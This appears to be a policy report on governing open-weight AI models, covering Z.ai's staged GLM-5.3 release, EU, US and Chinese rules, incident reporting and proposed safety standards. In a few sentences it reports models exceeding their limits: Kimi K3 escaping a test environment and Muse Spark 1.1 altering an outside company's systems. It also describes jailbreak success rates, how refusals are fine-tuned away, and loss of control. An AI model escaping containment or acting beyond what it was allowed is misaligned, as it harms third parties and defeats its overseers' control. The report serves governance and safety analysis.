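If vetted researchers get white-box access by receiving a copy of the weights, a leak would turn this stage into a public release. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. Running the research on the developer's own servers would reduce the risk of a leak.

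Results from the final, public stage are the hardest to interpret. People planning serious misuse may wait for the weights. Those who use the service may give up when a filter blocks them, so the developer never learns what the model would have helped them do. A low rate of misuse on a monitored service is therefore weak evidence that misuse will stay low after the weights are released. But a developer that finds a serious new kind of misuse has good reason to delay the release.

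It is also hard to decide how long the stages should last. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, cites an estimate that substantial research into a system's social and technical effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that spent nine months on a staged release today, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, might publish its weights after competitors had released something stronger, which would reduce both the marginal risk and the model's commercial value. Thinking Machines wants stages to move quickly enough for defenders' findings to remain relevant, which may leave too little time for the slower research.

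### Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use this time to test the model further and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments. The weights are now public on Hugging Face.

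This was a real staged release, though a short one. Z.ai publicly identified a dangerous capability and gave some defenders a head start, even though it had a commercial reason to publish quickly. But it fixed the length of the delay at the start. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), the weights were to follow two weeks after launch, once the company had completed additional safety evaluation. A fixed release date works as a safeguard only if the developer can postpone it when an evaluation finds a problem.

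Two weeks may be enough for a security team to search its own code with a new model, but it is often too short to write and test fixes and get customers to install them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 29 report which found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. A head start helps only partly against this kind of attack, because defenders can use it to repair existing flaws, but attackers can still work from every fix published later.

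Evidence from after the release also suggests that GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards remained weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent tests of this comparison would be useful. The figures matter mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 as released, since a capable attacker could train away even much stronger refusals.

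The claim about capability has some independent support. On September 17, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues judge that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They also judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, though defenders can benefit from the same skills.

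Z.ai's published scores do not measure the worst case. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports results from a single attempt at each of 1,507 tasks in one cyber test and 869 in another. The company restricted internet access to prevent cheating, which makes the scores a fairer measure of skill. But an attacker can try many times, and OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss shows that repeated attempts can raise the success rate considerably.

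GLM-5.3 also shows how much further training can change a model whose weights are already public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved the gains solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. Assessments of GLM-5.2 as released therefore understated what a skilled developer could make from it within about two months. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data or computing power, but some governments and large companies might. OpenAI found that cyber training barely improved gpt-oss, but evaluators can't safely assume the same of every model or training budget.

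Withholding GLM-5.3 would also have had a limited effect, because another well-funded group could still have started from GLM-5.2 and tried to reproduce the improvement. When a developer first publishes a model, it therefore has to consider what it expects to be able to do with the same weights later.

### The missing conditions for stopping

Thinking Machines calls its approach a high-level framework. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, what changes should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish more detailed criteria, including stop conditions.

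Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that should lead to stronger safeguards. They argue that open models need more cautious triggers than closed ones, because a developer cannot rely on monitoring and restricted access to limit the harm later. Amodei's July proposal for equal testing did not include this larger safety margin. To set the margin, Tse and colleagues would consider how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. But they also say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

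Even with a clear threshold, measurement error can leave the release decision uncertain. Suppose a developer decides not to publish any model that scores above 60 on a dangerous-capability test, and its model scores 58, with a plausible range of 54 to 62. The model passes if the developer uses the central estimate but fails if it uses the upper end. The upper end is the safer choice for a release that nobody can reverse, although it will also block some models whose true scores are below the limit. Wallace and colleagues report ranges several points wide in some of their tests, so such cases are likely to be common. More testing can narrow the range, but it will not reveal an attack the developer never thought to try.

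The developer also has to specify what happens after a stop condition is met. It could keep the model on a monitored service, remove a dangerous capability and test again, or wait until defences are adequate. Thinking Machines thinks a model that is too risky today may become safe to publish as society adapts. That is plausible if the risk is that the model will exploit flaws that software companies can repair. It is harder to say what would make a model with dangerous biological skills safe to publish, or who would confirm that the necessary defences were in place.

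For now, the company that wants to publish the model usually makes this decision itself. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

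## What do laws and official rules ask of open-weight developers?

The European Union (EU) places the heaviest legal duties on developers of open-weight models, although only the most powerful models face safety requirements. The United States relies on a few state laws and a voluntary federal testing programme, which reportedly excludes open models. China's binding rules mainly cover online services, and its guidance on open models is advisory. Once other people have copies of a model, its developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw it, but some of these rules are written as if the developer could.

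### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the company that develops the model and makes it available in Europe, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. A Chinese developer that publishes weights on Hugging Face can therefore come under the Act.

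A developer's duties under the Act depend on whether the model is open source and whether it poses "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

| Duty | Closed, no systemic risk | Open source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
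| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption for open-source models mostly covers paperwork. The safety duties in the last row apply only to models with systemic risk, which don't qualify for the exemption even if they are open-source. Every provider must publish a general summary of its training content, which gives outsiders some of the information that open-weight developers usually withhold, but not the data itself.

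To qualify, a developer must also release the model under a licence that lets users run, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit a model to research or require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because it requires a separate agreement for larger cloud sellers.

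The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost four times the threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those, so a model's total size can be a poor guide to whether it exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not.

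### What the Code of Practice expects

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help providers meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral, a French open-weight developer, committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code's documentation commitments contain the same exception for open-source models without systemic risk. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and much of it concerns work an open-weight developer can do before release. For example, evaluators should try to draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. For open-weight models, this suggests worst-case tests like the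 one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

The Code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. This is hard to achieve for an open model, since hardly any built-in safeguard has survived determined tampering in independent tests. A provider could find it easier to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that nobody can unlock it.

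The security commitments are easier to apply to open release. A provider has to protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

Open models fit least well with the Code's provisions on monitoring after release. The Code suggests collecting feedback from users and watching software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use a model. These methods can uncover a popular derivative or a widely shared attack, but not a model running on a private server. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers of open models to concentrate on adding safeguards before release, writing clear documentation, and telling later users about risks.

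The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

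### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into the original model. This threshold is intended to keep thousands of small firms that fine-tune open models from taking on duties meant for large developers.

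For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which corresponds to training the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens.

| Further training of Llama 3.1 405B | Operations | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.006% | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.4% | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% | Yes |

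Modifiers often do not know how much computing power the original developer used. If the original model poses systemic risk, they can instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold as the limit, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which they would reach for this model after about 1.4 trillion tokens. For other models, the substitute limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The new provider of a model without systemic risk has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the data it added.

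The test measures how much computing power a modification uses, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the result is. Someone can train away a model's refusals with far fewer than one billion tokens, so the most worrying derivatives usually fall well below the threshold. Several modifiers could also each add a fifth of the original computing power, one after another, without any of them becoming a provider.

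The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Changing the figure would not solve the main problem, though. A threshold low enough to cover removing a model's refusals would also cover a hospital adapting a model to its own records, and people who strip safeguards for malicious purposes would be unlikely to register as providers.

### Federal testing in the United States

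In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence of their risks, then acting if the evidence justified it, possibly by limiting access to some models. President Biden had requested the report in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

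CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, now does some of the monitoring that NTIA had in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 and had voluntary agreements to test unreleased models from five leading American developers. But Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose fairly easily.

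In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a wider voluntary programme. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4, officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two people familiar with the discussions, cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

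*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, also relies on unnamed sources and adds that the government may keep the framework private, so it is hard to tell exactly what the exclusion covers. It is also unclear what happens if a developer first offers a model through its own service and publishes the weights later. The exclusion does not seem to have stopped the government from studying open models after release, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September.

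### The dispute over the exclusion

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse its developer from testing. He points out that open models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Kimi K3 escaped a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and in August Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to give the successor less scrutiny just because anyone will be able to download it.

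The timing of the federal programme strengthens his case. A 30-day review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer of an open model cannot fix every copy afterwards.

A worst-case test of an open model is useful no matter how easily people can remove the model's safeguards. This is the better reply to the usual objection that testing those safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that distillation and fine-tuning can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. That is not entirely convincing, because distillation produces a different model, and customers who fine-tune a closed model normally do so on the developer's servers, where the developer can intervene.

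MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban models that fail. He accepts that some people would still obtain them, but thinks a ban could reach distribution platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would probably deter most businesses from using a banned model and make a very large one harder to run. It would work less well against someone who had already saved the weights and could run them unnoticed on a rented server or a laptop.

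Supporters of the exclusion worry more that regulation would harm competition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions on open models would limit innovation and give government more influence over access to information, and that officials should address cybersecurity threats in general without singling out one type of model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

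These are stronger arguments against a ban than against a voluntary test. If the government should not single out open models, it is hard to see why it should test only closed ones. The Cato Institute also cites a January 2026 study that found that open models reach more than 90 per cent of closed models' performance. It presents this as a benefit to users, but a narrowing gap also weakens the case for treating open models as too minor to test.

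MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because companies that do not cooperate could face export controls or other pressure. If he is right, open-weight developers have good reason to fear that testing would lead to restrictions. If the programme included open models, the burden of testing might also fall mainly on American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to the American government.

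The exclusion was a setback for Amodei, who had called for mandatory tests of both kinds of model. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 does not mandate tests either. It is voluntary and concerns the companies' internal controls and outside auditors. Meta and Nvidia publish open models, so the accord could affect how they prepare releases, but it does not cover the Chinese developers of the leading open models.

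### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

A developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased weights.

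An open-weight developer can meet most of these requirements because they concern disclosure and preparation. The law does not require developers to seek approval for a release or to keep the ability to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a shutdown capability, though only for models and derivatives under the developer's control. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

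New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027, and also has no general exemption for open weights. A smaller company can avoid some or all of the duties in both states, even if its model becomes widely used, because the duties depend partly on a company's revenue. A state may also struggle to enforce a fine against a foreign developer with no American office or assets.

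### China's rules for services and its guidance for open models

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in China, whether their models are open or closed. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and give less attention to the dangers of advanced models. A company that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

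Moonshot has these duties for its own public service, and so does any other company that offers Kimi to the Chinese public. The Measures do not cover a developer that only publishes weights. The rules therefore assign monitoring to companies that are able to do it, but they do not control what a developer may publish.

A Chinese policy from May 2026 requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An open-weight developer can supply tools for this but cannot make people who self-host an agent use them. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could turn some of its guidance into law.

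The guidance that deals most directly with open models comes from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The previous edition already showed growing concern about open models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes that edition as a roadmap for future standards.

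TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so the rules can be opaque and hard for outsiders to check. Users of an open model can weaken, bypass or remove its safeguards, and nobody can update every copy. The framework calls for developers, service providers and users to have separate, clearly defined responsibilities.

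According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that developers of open models work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, state which uses are prohibited, and clarify who is responsible for security. These recommendations do not assume that developers still control their models, but their effect depends on what happens to the information afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that statements of prohibited uses tend to disappear from the public records of derivative models within a few steps.

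The framework does not bind developers. Its stated purpose, in the preface, is to build a practical consensus, and China's foreign ministry described its contents as recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In December, DeepSeek published its own conditions for releasing weights, as reported in ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, but these are company policy, not law.

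Advice alone may not make developers disclose much. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of the models, or about 31. Many of the others may have been too weak to need extensive testing, so the figure does not show how many dangerous models went untested.

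### Reporting incidents that the developer cannot see

The European, American and Chinese rules differ in legal force, but under all of them developers should assess serious risks and tell others what they found. The EU and California also expect developers to protect unreleased weights. An open-weight developer can do all of this before release. Reporting incidents is harder because the developer may never hear about them.

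Suppose a criminal group downloads a powerful open model, fine-tunes it on a rented server and uses it to disable a hospital's computers. The hospital sees the attack but not which model was used. Investigators might identify the model if they seize the server, though the group could delete the files first.

| Rule | Who has to report | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
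| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model above the threshold | Within 15 days of discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
| China's 2025 cybersecurity incident rules | Operator of the affected network | When a serious incident occurs |

Under the European and American rules, the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. This is fair, since a developer cannot report what it does not know, but it also means that a developer can comply fully while regulators receive no reports about private copies. A low number of reports about an open model could reflect safe use or a lack of information, so it is not directly comparable to the number for a closed model whose developer checks millions of conversations.

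The Chinese rules require the victim to report, so the hospital would have to report the attack even if nobody knew that AI was involved. This captures more incidents but may reveal little about which model caused them. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that these reports go to the authorities and need not be made public. He adds that Z.ai removed a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Developers and users in other countries may therefore not hear about a problem even when Chinese officials do.

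If the group's fine-tuning gave the model the skill that made the attack possible, the original developer could argue that the incident did not involve its model. The group would be far below the EU's threshold for becoming a provider, so possibly no one would have to report the incident under the Code. In July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, asked who should be responsible for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting serious incidents and managing modified copies after a model's release. These responsibilities are not fully settled in European or American law either.

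Inference hosts and distribution platforms could supply some of the missing information. But a host that runs an unmodified model is not normally its provider under the AI Act, so the Code does not require it to report misuse to the developer or the Commission. Under the Code, providers should make it easy for deployers, modifiers and users to report incidents to them, but the Code cannot require those groups to report.

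## What would a shared standard for open models contain?

A shared standard could already require developers to protect unreleased weights, run worst-case tests and publish the results, and sign their files, because workable methods exist for all of these. It would be weakest at tracing derivatives and detecting misuse on private servers after release. Developers also have no agreed limits on when a model is too dangerous to publish.

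### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The fullest proposal is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It adapts a more general document that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. Many steps in the earlier document depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or undo a release. Tse and colleagues identify the steps that stop working once the weights are public, and suggest replacements. Their framework covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best models available, which leaves out most open models.

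A developer using the framework sets its risk thresholds by considering four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from a malicious user to a flaw in the training data.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, including after a well-funded group has fine-tuned it.
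- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better software security or the screening of DNA orders.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want open models to cross it at a lower level of capability than closed ones. A closed service can exclude some users, but public weights are available to everyone at once, including ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.

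Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension. This leaves room for context, but two careful assessors could weigh the same facts differently and reach opposite decisions. Tse and colleagues also write that the same capability could be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is. But public weights reach every society, including those with the weakest defences. A developer in a country with well-protected hospitals would have to consider hospitals elsewhere, and the framework gives no method for doing so.

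The judgement places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Use a staged release, vetted access or a hosted service |
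| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because the identity checks, filters and account bans that keep its risks tolerable on a closed service no longer apply once the weights are released. A staged release should therefore end in public weights only if evidence from the earlier stages justifies moving the model into the green zone. Tse and colleagues do not state this condition explicitly.

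The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not give its zone. According to the framework, Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, although Z.ai had announced the length of the delay in advance. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it has an interest in how readers judge that release.

### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they would add it if such evidence appeared. But the red lines they take from the earlier framework include loss of control, so a developer that follows both documents would still test for it.

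Their reason is fairly persuasive about where such an incident might begin, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on closed models in OpenAI's own tests. It is less persuasive about what happens next, because a developer can switch off a hosted model that misbehaves but not everyone's copies of an open one.

This difference affects commitments that governments and companies have already made. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. One of them, Mistral, publishes open weights, so it can keep the shutdown promise only for copies it runs itself.

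OpenAI has since suggested that all leading developers prove their safeguards work before they train models beyond agreed limits. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the limit or what passing would require, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A standard for open models that ignored loss of control would leave out the problem OpenAI wants to address first.

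### How other proposals compare

The case for a common standard rests largely on the differences in how developers behave today. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues add that Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help with weapons, while DeepSeek's open R1 outperformed it on general benchmarks. This shows that one company can restrict a model while another gives away one with similar general capabilities. It does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because those benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge.

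In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommended against open release of the most capable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). Its later *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) spreads responsibility across everyone who handles an open model. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) lists 15 measures for doing so, based on a workshop the partnership held with GitHub.

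Tse and colleagues cite the second version of Meta's own framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for publishing Llama 4 without a public assessment against the framework it had at the time.

| Proposal | Who sets the limits | What happens after release | What outsiders could check |
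|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Developers, starting from red lines by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab | Platforms and deployers take over identity checks and monitoring | Model cards, technical reports and test data |
| Özcan and colleagues | Government safety institutes should lead, with experts in fields such as biology | Governments and industries strengthen their defences | Test methods that the institutes document |
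| Srikumar and colleagues | The 15 measures do not include a common limit | Developers, modifiers, hosts and app makers share the work | Transparency reports |
| Meta | Meta | Meta acknowledges the lack of good monitoring methods | Its 2025 framework made no commitment to public disclosures |

Özcan and colleagues go furthest in separating the people who set the limits from those who want to publish. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly in any form.

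An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government define hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards. The standards institute NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this within six months, modelling the levels on the systems that American agencies already use for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to verify the safeguards. Examination before release would suit open models, because an examiner can still stop a mistake at that point.

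### Nine parts of a possible standard

A complete standard would need to cover the whole life of a model and assign each task to someone able to do it.

| Part | Who acts | What would count as compliance | Could an outsider check? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and its record | Developer | A record of sources, filters and the amount removed | Only with access to the data | Encouraging for biology in small models; weak for cybersecurity |
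| Security before release | Developer and any partner with a copy | Protection against theft until publication | Yes, by inspection | Past leaks show the need, but not which measures work best |
| Worst-case tests | Developer and independent testers | Published tests against a defined attacker | Yes; others can repeat them on the public weights | Good for finding danger; cannot prove safety |
| Stages and stop conditions | Developer and an outside reviewer | Limits set before testing, and a written decision | Yes, if the developer publishes both | Few real examples |
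| Signed files and documentation | Developer, and anyone who changes the file | A valid signature and a complete model card | Yes, by anyone | Strong for the file's identity; none for its behaviour |
| Platforms and hosts | Distribution platforms and inference hosts | Complete records, a removal process and checks for misuse | Partly; public pages but not private logs | Moderate for records; limited for preventing misuse |
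| Deployers' monitoring | Deployer | Logs, access limits and a responsible person | Only through an audit | Mostly expert advice |
| Incident sharing | Anyone who learns of a serious incident | A prompt report to a common body | Partly; unreported incidents stay hidden | Little so far |
| Derivatives | Whoever changes and republishes the model | A declared parent, restated terms and new tests after major changes | Only for public derivatives | Weak |

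Outsiders can check some of these tasks more easily because the weights are public, but the rest are as private as they would be at a closed company.

### What developers would do before release

A useful training record would state what kinds of text the developer removed, how it found them and how much it discarded. Developers rarely give this much detail. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open language models from 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer. None of the ten mentioned training against tampering, staged release or methods for tracing the model. The developers may have used methods they did not report.

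Outsiders cannot confirm a training record from the weights alone. Researchers are developing cryptographic "proof of training" methods that could let a developer show that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues report that producing such a proof for trillions of pieces of data currently takes too much computing power.

Admitting inspectors is more practical. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal systems. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The developer of an open model could make a similar arrangement before publishing the weights. But OpenAI signed these agreements directly with the evaluators, so a shared standard would need rules on who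 selects and pays evaluators and what they may publish.

The standard should also define the attacker assumed in worst-case tests, including the attacker's budget, tools and methods of changing the weights. Tse and colleagues would have developers retest the affected parts after a material change to the training data, training method, architecture, tools or form of release. A developer that tested a model for its own hosted service would therefore have to reassess it before publishing the weights.

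Public weights let any well-equipped laboratory check a developer's results by repeating its attack on the same model. Governments already test foreign models. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading closed American models in cybersecurity. Later tests cannot reverse a release, but they make it riskier for a developer to publish misleading results. Researchers need legal permission to run these tests, and Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open models do not consistently offer it and even use legal terms that obstruct good-faith tests of their safeguards.

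### What others would do after release

Srikumar and colleagues use sexual images made without a person's consent to show how several organisations could share the work. The developer can screen its training data for harmful content, and the developer and anyone who adapts the model can add filters. A hosting service can enforce rules against models built for this purpose. An app maker can detect such images and let users report them, and a social media company can limit their spread. No single measure is reliable, but someone trying to distribute the images has to get past several of them.

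They also distinguish reckless use from deliberate misuse. Documentation and product rules can help a careless company, but a criminal will ignore both. To protect people from criminals, governments may need measures outside the AI industry, such as better biosecurity. The drafters of a standard should not claim that it prevents weapons development just because it requires every deployer to keep logs.

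To share information about incidents, organisations need a common way to describe how serious they are. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards. It gives each jailbreak zero to three points for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*.

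Open models would need a different scale. Under the draft, a jailbreak gets three points for capability if it makes a model about as useful for cyberattacks as a version without safeguards. Anyone with the weights can usually produce that version, so this score would be of little use in assessing a new jailbreak for an open model. An incident report should describe what the altered model did, how much training it needed and whether the method works on related models. It should also name the tools used for comparison, because the draft scores each jailbreak against existing tools and the same score will mean something different in two years.

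A shared standard would need a rule for derivatives based on what someone changed. The EU's one-third test for modified models misses changes that remove refusals using little compute. The standard could require anyone who publishes a derivative to state whether it alters refusals or adds dangerous skills, and to retest the model if it does. Honest companies could comply at modest cost, but platforms would have to detect derivatives that others publish without labels. Casper and colleagues estimate that detecting them on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models.

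Developers adopt common terms that are simple and useful to them. In 2025, the Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a licence for AI models. By August 2026, 12 groups of publishers had used it for 48 models and sets of models, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). But OpenMDW gives users broad permission, so its spread does not show that developers would accept burdensome safety duties as readily.

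### Where reliable methods are missing

Casper and colleagues identify 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models. They fall under five parts of a standard.

| Part of the standard | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | (1) How well filtering works for different harms; (2) how to filter at scale across languages, media and model sizes; (3) how training data leads to unexpected abilities |
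| Built-in safeguards | (4) How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; (5) how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; (6) how to stop a model from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Worst-case tests | (7) How to build rigorous common tests; (8) which changes to the weights to test; (9) how to find the most effective attacks and defences; (10) how to test thousands of models |
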